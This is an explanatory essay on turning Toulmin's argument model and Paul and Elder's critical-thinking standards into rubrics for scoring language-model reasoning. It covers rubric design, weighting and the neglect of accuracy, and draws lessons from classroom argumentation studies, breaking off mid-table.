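# Critical-thinking frameworks as rubrics for scoring AI reasoning, and where they reward form over truth

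## The two frameworks and the kinds of AI text they are asked to score

A critical-thinking framework is a vocabulary for analyzing and judging reasoning. Some frameworks name the parts of an argument, such as its conclusion and evidence, while others name qualities of good reasoning, such as clarity or relevance. Teachers turn these into rubrics, which are lists of criteria with marks attached, and grade essays with them. Now that large language models write out their reasoning at length, evaluators have begun to grade it in much the same way. Two of the best-known frameworks are the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument and the elements and standards that Richard Paul and Linda Elder developed for American classrooms.

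Evaluators want such rubrics partly because some questions have no answer key. In a 1997 text reprinted in the course reader *Deep Learning*, Paul sorted questions into three kinds. Some have one right answer (what is the boiling point of lead?), some depend on taste (mountains or seashore?), and some have answers that are better or worse reasoned (how should a nation deal with its economic problems?). People ask language models many questions of the third kind, which have no answer key. In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) say this lack of a ground truth motivated their method, an automatic score that uses Toulmin's parts.

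Even when an answer key exists, it covers only the final answer, which a model can get right by guessing or by making two errors that cancel out. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) notes that reasoning may contain factual or logical errors even when the final answer is correct, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse that reasoning on another case. The paper scores legal reasoning with a separate rubric for each question, extracted automatically from court judgments because writing the rubrics by hand is laborious. A general framework avoids this work by using one rubric for every question, but a rubric written without reference to the question contains no facts against which to check the answer.

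### Toulmin's layout of an argument

Toulmin wrote *The Uses of Argument* (1958) to challenge an assumption common among English-speaking philosophers of the time, that any significant argument can take the form of a strict deduction like those in Euclid's geometry. He was not trying to help anyone grade essays. Philosophers mostly disliked the book, but teachers of speech communication in the United States took it up and, to his surprise, named its diagram "the Toulmin model".

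The model is based on an imagined exchange between someone who makes a claim and a challenger who keeps asking why. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) set out the challenger's questions in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the model. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system where people and language models edit an argument together. Its example of a city debating protected bike lanes is an everyday case that can illustrate these questions.

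In Toulmin's model, a speaker makes a *claim*, such as that the city should add protected bike lanes. When a challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker gives *grounds* (which Toulmin first called "data"), such as that streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. When the challenger asks "How do you get there?", the speaker gives a *warrant*, a general rule that justifies the step from grounds to claim. Here, the rule is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes for cyclists. If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker needs *backing* for it, such as transport safety studies and design guidelines. A *qualifier* limits how strongly or widely the claim holds ("especially on busy urban corridors"), and a *rebuttal* gives conditions under which it would fail, such as where removing a traffic lane would disrupt emergency access.

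Writers often leave the warrant unstated, and even a stated one is easy to confuse with the grounds. James Klumpp, whose essay Hitchcock and Verheij summarise, found that students have great difficulty telling the two apart when they must write each as a sentence. The usual test is that grounds report facts about the case, while a warrant is a rule that would apply to other cases too. The term "rebuttal" is also misleading, because in debating it means a reply to an opponent, but Toulmin used it for an exception to the speaker's own rule. Toulmin's examples of qualifiers are words such as "presumably", which show how strongly the claim is made, but the qualifier in the bike-lane example restricts the claim to certain streets. A rubric that gives a mark for a qualifier has to specify whether both kinds count.

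### Why good backing depends on the subject

Toulmin thought that arguments in every subject share this layout, but that the standards for judging their content vary by subject. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) retells his illustration, in which one warrant lets a speaker conclude that a whale is a mammal, another that someone from Bermuda is British, and a third that someone from Saudi Arabia is Muslim. The three warrants have the same form and function, but different kinds of backing: a system of biological classification for the whale, the statutes on British nationality for the Bermudan (in the 1950s), and statistics on religious belief for the Saudi Arabian.

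The illustration reflects Toulmin's argument about what formal logic can do. Suppose that all of Jack's sisters have red hair and that Anne is one of them. If the speaker can see all the sisters, the evidence already includes Anne's red hair, and no reasoning is needed. Toulmin called such arguments analytic and thought them rare. Usually the speaker saw the sisters earlier and infers that Anne, who is elsewhere, has red hair today, though she may have dyed it. The evidence then does not include the conclusion, so rearranging the premises cannot settle the matter, and one has to ask whether this kind of evidence is good enough for this kind of conclusion. Toulmin thought the answer had to come from studying how people in a field actually argue, and he expected it to change as the field did.

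Critics replied that this lets specialists certify their own field and leaves outsiders no basis for objecting to its standards. Hitchcock and Verheij collect several attempts to answer this objection, and James Freeman's is probably the most useful to someone writing a rubric. Freeman sorts warrants by how one would establish their reliability: by reflection alone, by observation, by looking up an institution's rules, or by a value judgment. The bike-lane warrant depends on observation, so a scorer should look for studies. A warrant about who has right of way at a junction would call for the traffic code. A scorer can notice that backing is present without knowing the subject, but needs some knowledge of the subject to judge the backing's quality.

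### Paul and Elder's elements and standards

Like Toulmin, the American philosopher Richard Paul was impatient with formal logic. In *Reflections on the Nature of Critical Thinking, Its History, Politics, and Barriers*, Paul (2011) recalls deciding in the 1960s that logic, with its focus on validity and deduction, was a poor tool for assessing how people reason. In the following decade he took notes on many authors, including Toulmin. In 1980 the California State University system ordered formal instruction in critical thinking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. Paul founded the Center for Critical Thinking at Sonoma State University that same year, according to the Foundation for Critical Thinking's *Richard William Paul Obituary* (2015). Linda Elder, his co-author, is an educational psychologist who has taught psychology and critical thinking to college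 students.

Paul and Elder's framework has two layers that matter for scoring. One is a list of eight elements of thought that they hold to be present in all reasoning. In the bike-lane argument, the *purpose* is to reduce injuries and the *question* is whether to build the lanes. The *information* is the injury figures, and the *inference* runs from those figures to the recommendation. The *assumptions* include that cyclists will use the lanes, and the *concepts* include what makes a lane "protected". The *point of view* is a cyclist's more than a shopkeeper's, and the *implications* include less room for parking. Information corresponds roughly to Toulmin's grounds, and an unstated warrant would be one of the assumptions. Purpose and point of view have no place in Toulmin's layout.

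The second layer consists of the intellectual standards, which a reader uses to judge the quality of the elements. Elder and Paul's *Universal Intellectual Standards* describes eight, and the University of Louisville's *Paul-Elder Critical Thinking Framework* adds significance as a ninth. The table puts each standard's question into plain words and shows one way the bike-lane argument could fail it.

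| Standard | Question | A failure in the bike-lane argument |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly does this mean? | "The city should do more for bikes" |
| Accuracy | Is it true, and how could we check? | The injury figures are wrong |
| Precision | Can you be more specific? | "Fewer injuries", with no number |
| Relevance | How does it bear on the question? | A paragraph on the history of the bicycle |
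| Depth | Does it deal with the complexities? | Nothing on junctions, where a lane's protection stops |
| Breadth | Is there another point of view? | Nothing on bus passengers or shopkeepers |
| Logic | Does the conclusion follow? | Injuries fell on one street, so every street needs a lane |
| Significance | Is this the most important consideration? | Most of the text concerns the colour of the paint |
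| Fairness | Does it represent others' views honestly? | Opponents appear only as people who hate cyclists |

Elder and Paul meant these as questions for teachers to ask students repeatedly, until the students began to ask them unprompted. The questions became a means of assessment when institutions adopted the framework. The American Forensic Association's *Paul-Elder Critical thinking Model* quotes an account saying that Louisville adopted it because the university needed a common vocabulary for a quality-improvement plan whose results had to be measurable. Paul and Elder themselves published a "master rubric" in *A Guide for Educators to Critical Thinking Competency Standards* (2007). Marking a finished text differs from teaching because the scorer has no student present to answer questions such as "how could we check that?"

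Elder writes in *Richard Paul's Contributions to the Field of Critical Thinking Studies* that Paul assembled the standards from those that skilled reasoners typically use. That is a sensible way to build a teaching tool, but it gives no evidence that texts which meet the standards have true conclusions more often. Toulmin would also have disliked the word "universal" in the title, although the disagreement is smaller than it looks. "How could we check that?" is a fair question in any subject, even though the kind of check needed depends on the subject.

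### Where truth enters, and where it does not

Paul and Elder's list includes accuracy, which they illustrate with the clear but false statement that most dogs weigh over 300 pounds. Toulmin's model has no equivalent. It describes the layout of an argument, so invented injury figures for the bike lanes would still be the grounds, and the layout would still be complete.

Toulmin did allow for doubts about the facts. According to Hitchcock and Verheij, a challenger who disputes the data can demand a preliminary argument that establishes them. But that argument has the same layout as the main one, with grounds of its own, and the exchange moves on once the challenger accepts those grounds, which a badly informed challenger may do too soon. Vink and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested GroundWork with four professionals, including a lawyer and an immunologist. The participants distinguished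 the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from the weight it deserves, which they judged by things like its source's authority and how recent it was. The study was small, but most lawyers would probably agree with that distinction.

Neither Paul and Elder's framework nor Toulmin's tests for truth on its own. Paul and Elder include an accuracy standard, but someone still has to carry out a truth check, which means testing the statement against something outside the text, such as a source, a calculation, a proof checker or an expert. A scorer who gives an accuracy mark without this check has scored how plausible the text sounds.

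### Valid, sound and cogent

Philosophers have three words for an argument that succeeds, and rubrics often mix them up. An argument is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and it is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines both terms in this way. Here is an invalid argument:

> All mammals breathe air, and whales breathe air.
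> Therefore whales are mammals.

Everything in it is true, including the conclusion, but the reasoning is bad, because lizards breathe air too. An answer key would give it full marks. The next argument is valid and unsound:

> All whales are fish, and all fish breathe through gills.
> Therefore all whales breathe through gills.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is false because the first premise is false. A scorer who checks only whether each step follows from the last will find nothing wrong with the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* describes logic as "truth-preserving but not truth-detecting", meaning that valid reasoning from true premises leads to a true conclusion but can't establish that the premises are true.

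Most practical arguments are not valid and do not try to be, since their warrants hold only for the most part. For these the better test is whether the argument is *cogent*, which on the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria means that its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it. This one is not:

> Injuries fell on two streets in the year after they got protected lanes.
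> Therefore protected lanes will cut injuries in every city.

The premise may well be acceptable, and it is relevant, but two streets in one year are far too few to support the conclusion. The argument would have failed on relevance if the premise had been that cyclists like the lanes, and on acceptability if nobody could trace the injury figures to a source.

"Sound" is the only one of the three words that guarantees a true conclusion. "Acceptable" is weaker than "true", since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a premise as acceptable if it is true or acceptable in some other way, such as by being reasonable under uncertainty. A false premise can therefore pass, especially if the scorer does not know the subject. Some writers use "cogent" more strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on critical thinking requires true premises that make the conclusion probable.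 Two careful scorers with different textbooks could disagree about the same paragraph, so the rubric should define "cogent".

### Traces, justifications and essays

The reasoning a scorer sees can take several forms, and a criterion that suits one may be unfair to another. A *reasoning trace*, often called a "chain of thought", is the text a model writes before its answer. It tends to be untidy, with false starts and filler such as "Let's see", which Kim and Yang remove before they score how one step leads to the next. If a trace makes a wrong claim and later corrects it, the correction arguably counts in its favour.

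A *justification* is the explanation a model gives the reader with or after its answer. A wrong claim in a justification is simply a mistake, and the reader may believe it. A justification can also be much neater than the work that preceded it, and may leave out the consideration that decided the answer. A good score for it therefore rates only the explanation and does not show how the model reached the answer. The reasoning trace may not show this either, since nothing guarantees that it records the computation that produced the answer.

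A *free-standing essay* consists entirely of its argument, with no separate answer to check it against. This is the form closest to what teachers have always marked. *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2025) introduces a rubric for skills such as evaluating evidence and drawing conclusions, which people used to score student essays of this kind, and explores whether language models could do the same.

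How a scorer should treat an unstated warrant depends on the form of the text. Informal logicians usually follow the principle of charity and supply whatever warrant makes the argument most credible. That seems right for a reasoning trace, which the model did not write to persuade anyone. In an essay for strangers, a missing warrant may be the very fault the rubric is meant to catch. Without a rule on this point, scorers will give the same text different marks even when they all read it correctly.

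Increasingly, the scorer is a *language-model judge*, a language model that an evaluator instructs to apply a rubric to another model's text. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the text and the criteria. The judge returns a mark for each criterion, one overall mark, or a verdict on which of two texts is better, sometimes with reasons. Kim and Yang complain that engineers often cannot see which step in the reasoning earned which mark. A judge given only the prompt can assess clarity from the text, but it has to check the injury figures against what it retained from training, unless the evaluator also gives it the source or a way to look it up.

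## Turning the frameworks into a scoring sheet

Paul and Elder's standards are questions to ask someone who can reply, and Toulmin's parts are labels on a diagram, so neither framework produces a mark. To get one, a rubric writer has to choose the text to score, split the framework into criteria, describe what earns each mark, weight the criteria and decide how to combine the marks.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists four properties that a rubric's criteria need. The criteria should be explicit (written out in words), structured (organised by stated relationships), decomposable (divided into units that stand on their own) and verifiable (different scorers can apply them independently and get the same result). "Is this a good case for bike lanes?" is too vague to meet this standard, while "Does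 the text give a condition under which the lanes would be a mistake?" comes much closer. But "verifiable" describes the scoring, so two scorers can agree that the text gives such a condition even if the condition is nonsense.

### Choosing what to score

A rubric can apply to a finished response or to each step of the reasoning behind it. Chen and colleagues call these output-level and process-level rubrics. Scoring each step can catch a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. However, someone has to divide the reasoning into steps, and many criteria make no sense for a single step. A line of a calculation, for example, doesn't need a rebuttal. Toulmin's parts belong to a whole argument, so they suit a finished justification or essay better than a line of a reasoning trace.

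The task also affects the score. Insight Assessment's *The Holistic Critical Thinking Scoring Rubric*, a guide for rating essays and presentations, advises raters to pick work whose author had to explain their thinking as well as give a conclusion. The same applies to a language model. If the prompt told it to answer in one sentence, that limit explains a low mark for backing.

A long response may make several claims. The scorer should write down the main one before marking anything, because two scorers who pick different main claims are marking different arguments.

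### One overall mark or several

A *holistic* rubric gives one overall mark, an *analytic* rubric gives a separate mark for each quality, and an *atomic* rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Insight Assessment's holistic rubric gives a 4, or "strong", to work that consistently does all or almost all of six things, such as interpreting evidence accurately and drawing warranted conclusions. Holistic scoring is quick and lets a rater weigh a text's strengths against its faults, but two raters can both give a 3 for quite different reasons, and readers can't tell this from the marks.

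The evidence is mixed on whether smaller questions also produce more accurate marks. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) measured how closely language models and people agreed when ranking the same texts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave one overall mark for how well a response followed instructions, its agreement with people was 0.54. When it answered a list of yes-or-no questions in a single request, agreement fell to 0.17, partly because it heavily favoured "yes". Putting each question in a separate request raised agreement to 0.46, still below the overall mark. On one set of student essays, where the overall rubric was very complicated, separate marks agreed with people more closely than the overall mark did.

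*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had four language models judge how well a reference supported an answer. On one dataset, a holistic rubric, which scores the whole answer at once, was more accurate for all four models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gap came from answers the reference only partly supported. On another dataset, splitting the answer into small statements and judging each one worked at least as well. A judge that checks statements one by one may miss what the answer leaves out.

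Chen and colleagues cite a starker result from legal work, where rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.91 when scorers compared texts in pairs. Scoring each criterion separately is therefore hard to defend as generally more accurate, but it lets a reader see which criterion earned which points and object to a particular score.

### General or question-specific criteria

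A general criterion, such as "the text gives grounds", applies to any argument. A question-specific one might be "the text mentions that the lanes' protection stops at junctions". *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds with language models that graded student programs. On 150 solutions to algorithm problems, the models' marks had a correlation with human marks of 0.56 under a general rubric and 0.83 under question-specific ones. On 80 exam scripts from a programming course, the correlation reached 0.90 under both kinds.

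The graders also saw a model solution, and most exam scripts resembled it, while the algorithm problems allowed many approaches. A general rubric probably did well on the exam because the model solution supplied the facts that the rubric lacked, but an open question about city policy rarely comes with a model solution.

Chen and colleagues also describe a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the list fails to predict at all. Evaluators may rarely encounter such a measure, but the proof is a reason not to expect one list to suit every task.

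Question-specific criteria take more work to write. Having a language model write them reduces that work but can produce criteria that fail correct answers. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared six hand-written checks for a set of reports with twelve generated ones. Both lists caught every flawed report, but the hand-written checks passed about 96 per cent of the correct reports and the generated ones only 4 per cent. This was because nearly all the generated checks that failed a correct report required content that the task had not asked for. Rewriting either list as a paragraph, or marking each check from 1 to 5, hardly changed these figures.

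### Splitting the frameworks into single questions

Paul and Elder's eight elements and nine standards could produce 72 questions, one for each pairing. UT Permian Basin's *Critical Thinking Rubric* avoids this by giving each element a row and writing the standards into the descriptions. To get the top mark for assumptions, a student must identify them accurately, and the assumptions must also be "consistent, reasonable, valid". A student who candidly identifies a bad assumption and one who fails to identify any can both get a 2 out of 4, so the mark does not distinguish between them.

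The usual remedy is to put one question in each criterion. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a set of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics, made this one of five rules for their criteria:

- A criterion must itself be correct and precise.
- The list must cover everything a perfect response needs, without repeating anything.
- Each criterion must test exactly one thing.
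- The answer must be true or false, and most readers should agree on it.
- The criterion must include all the information a scorer needs to apply it.

Even a single standard may need splitting. The University of Louisville's questions for logic include whether a text's parts make sense together and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. A text can be consistent and still offer too little evidence for its conclusion. A criterion for logic should therefore use only one of these questions. The second bears more directly on whether to believe the claim.

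The rule against repetition is a reason to leave out some of Paul and Elder's standards. An argument that ignores exceptions would lose marks under both breadth and Toulmin's rebuttal, and a vague argument would lose marks under both clarity and precision. Depth, significance and fairness overlap less with Toulmin's parts, but scoring them requires knowing what matters in the debate. That leaves clarity, accuracy, relevance and logic. The last three roughly match Govier's tests for a cogent argument, with accuracy in place of acceptability.

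### Describing each mark

The simplest scale is yes or no. It leaves little room for dispute, but it gives no credit for a partly met criterion. Pathak and colleagues' exam rubric awarded each point in full or not at all. When the model graded one point at a time, it usually gave zero unless the code met that point completely, and its totals, out of 35, averaged 11.5 marks below the human graders'. When it was given the whole rubric at once, its totals averaged about 3 marks above theirs.

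A scale with more steps allows partial credit, but only if the rubric describes each step. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* also tested a generic scale from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, with only a 5 counting as a pass. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models passed 12, 56 and 79 per cent of the same correct reports, respectively. Because the scale didn't define a 5, the results depended on how readily each model gave top marks.

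The descriptions of different scores also must not overlap. UT Permian Basin's row for assumptions lists failing to identify them under both 1 and 2, so a scorer has to choose between those scores by general impression.

The sheet below uses marks from 0 to 3, as the University of New Orleans' *Critical Thinking Rubric* does. Four marks are few enough to describe, and because the number is even, an undecided scorer has no middle mark to choose.

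| Mark | Toulmin's six parts | Clarity, relevance, logic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stated explicitly and tied to the claim | No lapse | Every factual statement passes a truth check |
| 2 | Stated, but the reader must work out how it bears on the claim | Small lapses that leave the main argument intact | Errors, but none that the claim depends on |
| 1 | Hinted at but not stated | A lapse that weakens the main argument | An error that weakens the support for the claim |
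| 0 | Absent | The main argument is unintelligible, off the question or does not follow | The claim or its main grounds are false |

### The ten-criterion sheet

The scoring sheet has ten criteria, each worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 30. Six are Toulmin's parts of an argument, and four are Paul and Elder's standards.

| Criterion | Question for the scorer | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
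| Claim | Does the text state the answer it argues for? | The text alone |
| Grounds | Does it offer facts in support? | The text alone |
| Warrant | Does it state the rule that leads from those facts to the claim? | The text alone |
| Backing | Does it give support for that rule? | The text alone |
| Qualifier | Does it state how strongly or how widely the claim holds? | The text alone |
| Rebuttal | Does it give conditions under which the claim would fail? | The text alone |
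| Clarity | Can a reader tell what each statement means? | The text alone |
| Relevance | Does each statement bear on the question? | Judgement of fit |
| Logic | Would the grounds, if true, be enough for the claim? | Judgement of fit |
| Accuracy | Are the factual statements true? | Knowledge of the subject |

Scorers follow a few fixed rules instead of deciding these points for themselves. The claim earns a 3 if it is explicit and answers the question, since it cannot be tied to itself. Qualifiers of strength and scope both count. A reply to an opponent counts as a rebuttal only if it also gives a condition under which the claim would fail. Scorers do not supply a missing warrant, even if it seems obvious. This last rule would be harsh on a reasoning trace, so the sheet is for justifications and essays.

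Here is a short text to mark:

> The city should add protected bike lanes, because streets that have them see fewer cyclist injuries.

It earns 3 each for claim, grounds, clarity and relevance, and 0 each for warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal, because it contains none of them. Logic gets a 1, because the city may have put the lanes on streets that were already safer. Accuracy adds 3 if the injury figures are right, for a total of 16, but nothing if somebody invented them, which leaves 13. The writer could regain those 3 points without correcting the figures by adding a rebuttal, "unless the lanes would block ambulances".

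### What a scorer has to know

Toulmin's six parts are *presence criteria*, which a text meets by containing something. A careful reader who knew nothing about traffic could score all six, because even the top mark requires only that the text connect the part to the claim. Scoring clarity also takes little outside knowledge, at least when the text avoids technical terms. Together, the six parts and clarity account for 21 of the 30 points.

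For relevance and logic, worth 6 points together, the scorer judges how statements fit each other and the question. Some knowledge of the subject often helps. Anyone can see that the colour of the paint has no bearing on injuries, but judging whether two streets and one year are enough evidence takes a rough idea of how much injury counts vary by chance.

Accuracy carries 3 points, a tenth of the total, and is the hardest criterion to mark. The scorer has to find every factual statement, check each one, and turn the results into one mark. A paragraph with twelve factual statements may need twelve checks, while noticing that it contains a rebuttal takes one reading. Some statements, such as a forecast of next year's injuries, cannot be checked yet. The scoring sheet also needs a rule for when the scorer has not checked accuracy. Grand Valley State University's *Critical Thinking Rubric* (2025)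 uses a blank, not a zero, for a student who did not complete the assignment, and a blank would also suit an unchecked accuracy mark. The total is then out of 27, so anyone who sees it knows that a check is missing.

### Weights and totals

If every criterion has the same weight, each framework's share of the score depends on how many criteria the writer split it into. Toulmin's model has six parts, so it gets 18 of the 30 points, while accuracy is a single criterion and gets 3. Splitting accuracy into "are the figures right?" and "do the sources exist?" would double its points, even if nobody had decided that truth mattered more.

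Even Toulmin's parts arguably deserve unequal weights. Purdue OWL's *Toulmin Argument*, an online writing guide, treats claim, grounds and warrant as fundamental to every argument. Texas A&M University's *TAMU Toulmin Argument Assignment Attributed* (2023) calls for warrants and backing only "if needed". On the ten-criterion sheet, a short argument that omits a warrant every reader already accepts still loses 3 points, and 3 more for the missing backing. Marking those parts only where the argument needs them would be fairer, but the scorer would then have to judge the need, which requires information beyond the text.

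Akyürek and colleagues set weights individually. Their experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number from −10 to 10, leaving out 0. A negative weight penalises a fault, such as discussing a section of tax law that does not apply. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights:

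> score = (weights of the criteria met) ÷ (all positive weights)

Suppose a bike-lane rubric has three positive criteria: reporting that injuries fell on the two trial streets (+10), noting that protection stops at junctions (+6) and mentioning bus stops (+4). It also has one negative criterion, giving a figure other than 40 for last year's injuries (−8). A response that meets the first and third criteria scores 14 out of 20, or 0.7. If it also gets the figure wrong, it scores 6 out of 20, or 0.3. A factual error lowers the score far more here than on the ten-criterion sheet, and the scorer can spot it without outside knowledge because the criterion contains the right number.

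Adding marks, whatever their weights, lets a high mark on one criterion make up for a low mark on another. This suits qualities that trade off, and it limits the effect of a single wrong mark. A scoring sheet can instead require minimums, such as a 2 on accuracy before any other points count. Good structure then can't make up for poor accuracy, but one scoring mistake can fail a good text. Huynh and colleagues saw a form of this sensitivity when they counted one essay as better than another only if it did at least as well on every criterion, because a disagreement about any single criterion could change the result.

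Adding up the marks also treats every criterion as independent, a weakness Chen and colleagues draw from recent work on rubric scores. But some criteria make sense only if the text meets another. Backing supports a warrant, so a text with no warrant should not earn full marks for backing. A rubric writer could cap the mark for backing at the mark for the warrant. The ten-criterion sheet has no caps or minimums, so its arithmetic is easy to follow, but it is open to all these faults.

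### How published rubrics handle accuracy

The sheet's low weight for accuracy is not unusual. Texas A&M University's *Rubric* for a Toulmin essay gives up to 20 points for each of five criteria: controlling idea, specific evidence, structure, depth of reasoning, and conventions such as grammar and citation style. It mentions Toulmin's claim and grounds but never his warrant, backing or qualifier. Several requirements are numerical: five or six sources, at least eight citations, and no more than five language errors for an A. No criterion covers whether the claims are true. A teacher who recognised an invented statistic could take points off under evidence, but the rubric doesn't require teachers to check for one. Conventions are worth a fifth of the marks, twice accuracy's share on the ten-criterion sheet.

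Grand Valley State University's rubric has three rows, each marked 1 to 4, for explaining the issue, taking a position and drawing conclusions. It has no row for accuracy either, but it relies more on what the scorer knows. A 2 for explanation means that the student left out "some important details" and a 1 means that most are missing, and only someone familiar with the issue can tell what was left out. The rubric was modeled on the *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric* from AAC&U, a group of American colleges and universities, which intended it for institutions reviewing student learning and "not for grading". Errors in individual marks may partly cancel out across hundreds of students, but they can't when an evaluator scores a single AI response.

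Insight Assessment instructs raters to focus only on the reasoning process and to ignore content knowledge and technical skill, because a strength or weakness in either could distract them. This makes sense in a course that tests knowledge separately, but less so for a language model's advice, because anyone who acts on it also needs the facts to be right.

PRBench comes closest to building truth into the criteria. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each, for a total of 19,356 criteria. The rubrics have separate categories for legal accuracy and financial accuracy. One criterion, worth the maximum of 10, requires the correct definition of a bank's liquidity ratio and gives the formula, so the scorer only has to compare the response with it. Other experts later reviewed the criteria and judged 93.9 per cent of them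 accurate, relevant and well constructed. That figure does not measure whether scorers applied the criteria correctly.

Even so, the same rubric gives 10 points for stating at least three numerical early-warning triggers. It lists examples of suitable triggers, but three badly chosen numbers could still satisfy the wording. Another 10 points depend on naming all four listed steps, which seems to conflict with the rule that each criterion test one thing. Expert authors can write the right answer into a criterion when there is only one, as with the liquidity ratio, but when several answers would do, they too tend to check only whether the response includes one.

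## What educators learned from scoring student arguments

By the late 1990s, science-education researchers were analysing students' arguments with Toulmin's model, and they ran into many of the problems that people now face when scoring a language model's reasoning. Coders struggled to decide which sentence was the warrant, and some well-built arguments supported bad science. In the same years, testing companies began to mark essays with software, and critics later showed that the software would give high marks to falsehoods and even to gibberish.

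### Five levels of classroom argument

In *TAPping into Argumentation*, Erduran, Simon and Osborne (2004) turned Toulmin's model into a measure of classroom discussion. They worked with 12 teachers in the London area whose pupils, aged 12 to 14, argued about questions such as whether a new zoo deserved funding. The researchers recorded the lessons, transcribed them and labelled the parts of each argument.

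Their first measure counted the parts of each argument. A claim with grounds had two parts, a claim with grounds and a warrant had three, and so on up to five (they did not count qualifiers). Each teacher gave the zoo lesson twice, a year apart, to different classes. Arguments were significantly more elaborate the second time, although the change was not significant for four of the 12 teachers. There were no control lessons, so the teachers' training may not have been the cause.

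A count gives a rebuttal the same value as backing. For small-group discussions the researchers used a second measure, which puts most of the weight on rebuttals:

| Level | What the exchange contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A claim against another claim, with no support for either |
| 2 | Claims with grounds, warrants or backing, but no rebuttal |
| 3 | Claims with support, and an occasional weak rebuttal |
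| 4 | A claim with a clearly identifiable rebuttal |
| 5 | An extended argument with more than one rebuttal |

"Rebuttal" here means roughly what it does in debate, a reply that attacks the other side's support. The researchers explain the ranking with the example of a creationist and a Darwinist who each state a belief and the evidence for it. The two could go on forever, because neither has reason to reconsider until the other attacks the evidence or the warrant.

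To try out the levels, Erduran and colleagues analysed 43 group discussions from 23 lessons taught by the six teachers who had been most effective in the first year. Over the school year, the share of arguments at Level 3 or above rose from 40 to 55 per cent, and the share at Level 1 fell from 22 to 15 per cent. Level 2 was the most common level at the start. The researchers did not claim statistical significance, and the topics changed during the year (from a zoo to a leisure centre, for example), so the rise is encouraging but weak evidence that the teaching worked.

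### Telling grounds from warrants

One pupil said, "Zoos are horrible, I am totally against zoos". Either half could be the claim. The coders chose the second half, partly because the task was to take a side and partly because they could hear on the tape where the emphasis fell. A scorer with only a transcript or a model's written answer can't hear emphasis.

A longer example was harder to label. A pupil who opposes zoos might argue that they are horrible because they treat animals badly, and that animals suffer psychologically when people treat them badly. The researchers labelled "zoos are horrible" as the grounds, the bad treatment as the warrant and the suffering as the backing. But another reader could call the bad treatment the grounds, because it is a fact about zoos, and the statement about suffering the warrant, because it is a general rule. On that reading the argument has no backing,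 and the same argument would score 3 points lower on the ten-criterion sheet.

The coders of the zoo lessons agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. The worksheets helped by prompting pupils for a position, then reasons, then ideas to support the reasons, then further information. In more loosely structured lessons, the coders found claims and rebuttals easy to spot but had trouble separating grounds from warrants and warrants from backing. The five levels avoid this difficulty by treating all three as one kind of support. Erduran recounts in *Methodological Foundations in the Study of Argumentation in Science Classrooms* that Anat Zohar and Flora Nemet had already merged the three in a 2002 study of students' written arguments.

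A rubric for AI reasoning could do the same. The scorer could then no longer report that a warrant is missing, which is sometimes the most useful thing to know about an argument. But that report has little value if two careful scorers can't agree on whether the warrant is there.

### Good structure and wrong science

One Level 4 example comes from a lesson on the phases of the moon. Pupils had a card stating that the part of the moon that gives out light does not always face us. In a clear and correct rebuttal, one pupil said that the moon gives out no light, since what we see comes from the sun.

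The levels don't require an argument to be correct. *Analytic Frameworks for Assessing Dialogic Argumentation in Online Learning Environments* (Clark, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) applies the same scale to an exchange from an online science forum in which the wrong side wins. Fran thinks that objects in the same room stay at different temperatures because some conduct heat better than others. Amy answers, correctly, that conductivity only affects how quickly an object reaches room temperature. Fran replies with an experiment in which a piece of metal and a piece of plastic sat in hot water and the metal was hotter after 30 seconds, and Amy gives in.

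Fran's measurement may well be accurate, but it only shows that metal heats up faster, as Amy had said. Clark and colleagues nevertheless rate the exchange at Level 4, and at Level 5 on a modified scale devised by Douglas Clark and Victor Sampson. Both ratings depend on Fran's mistaken reply, because that reply is a rebuttal that attacks Amy's support. If Fran had accepted Amy's explanation, which was correct, the exchange would have had no such rebuttal and would have been rated Level 2 on the original scale.

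The levels can still be useful. Clark and colleagues think a structural scale suits a course that aims to teach students how to argue, especially if the topics vary, because the scale doesn't have to be rewritten for each topic. If the aim is for students to learn science by arguing, the scorer also has to assess the science.

*Assessment of the ways students generate arguments in science education* (Sampson and Clark, 2008) compares the available scoring frameworks on three features. *Structure* is which parts an argument has and how they fit together. *Content* is what the student claims about the subject, including whether the science is right. *Justification* is how the student supports the claim, for instance with data or an appeal to a textbook. Here the word does not refer to a model's explanation to its reader. A framework can have strict criteria for one of these features and none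 for another, as the table shows. The table's second and third rows follow Erduran's accounts of Zohar and Nemet's study and of a 2005 framework by William Sandoval and Kelli Millwood.

| Framework | What earns a high rating | Effect of a scientific error |
|---|---|---|
| Erduran and colleagues' levels | Clear rebuttals, and more of them | None |
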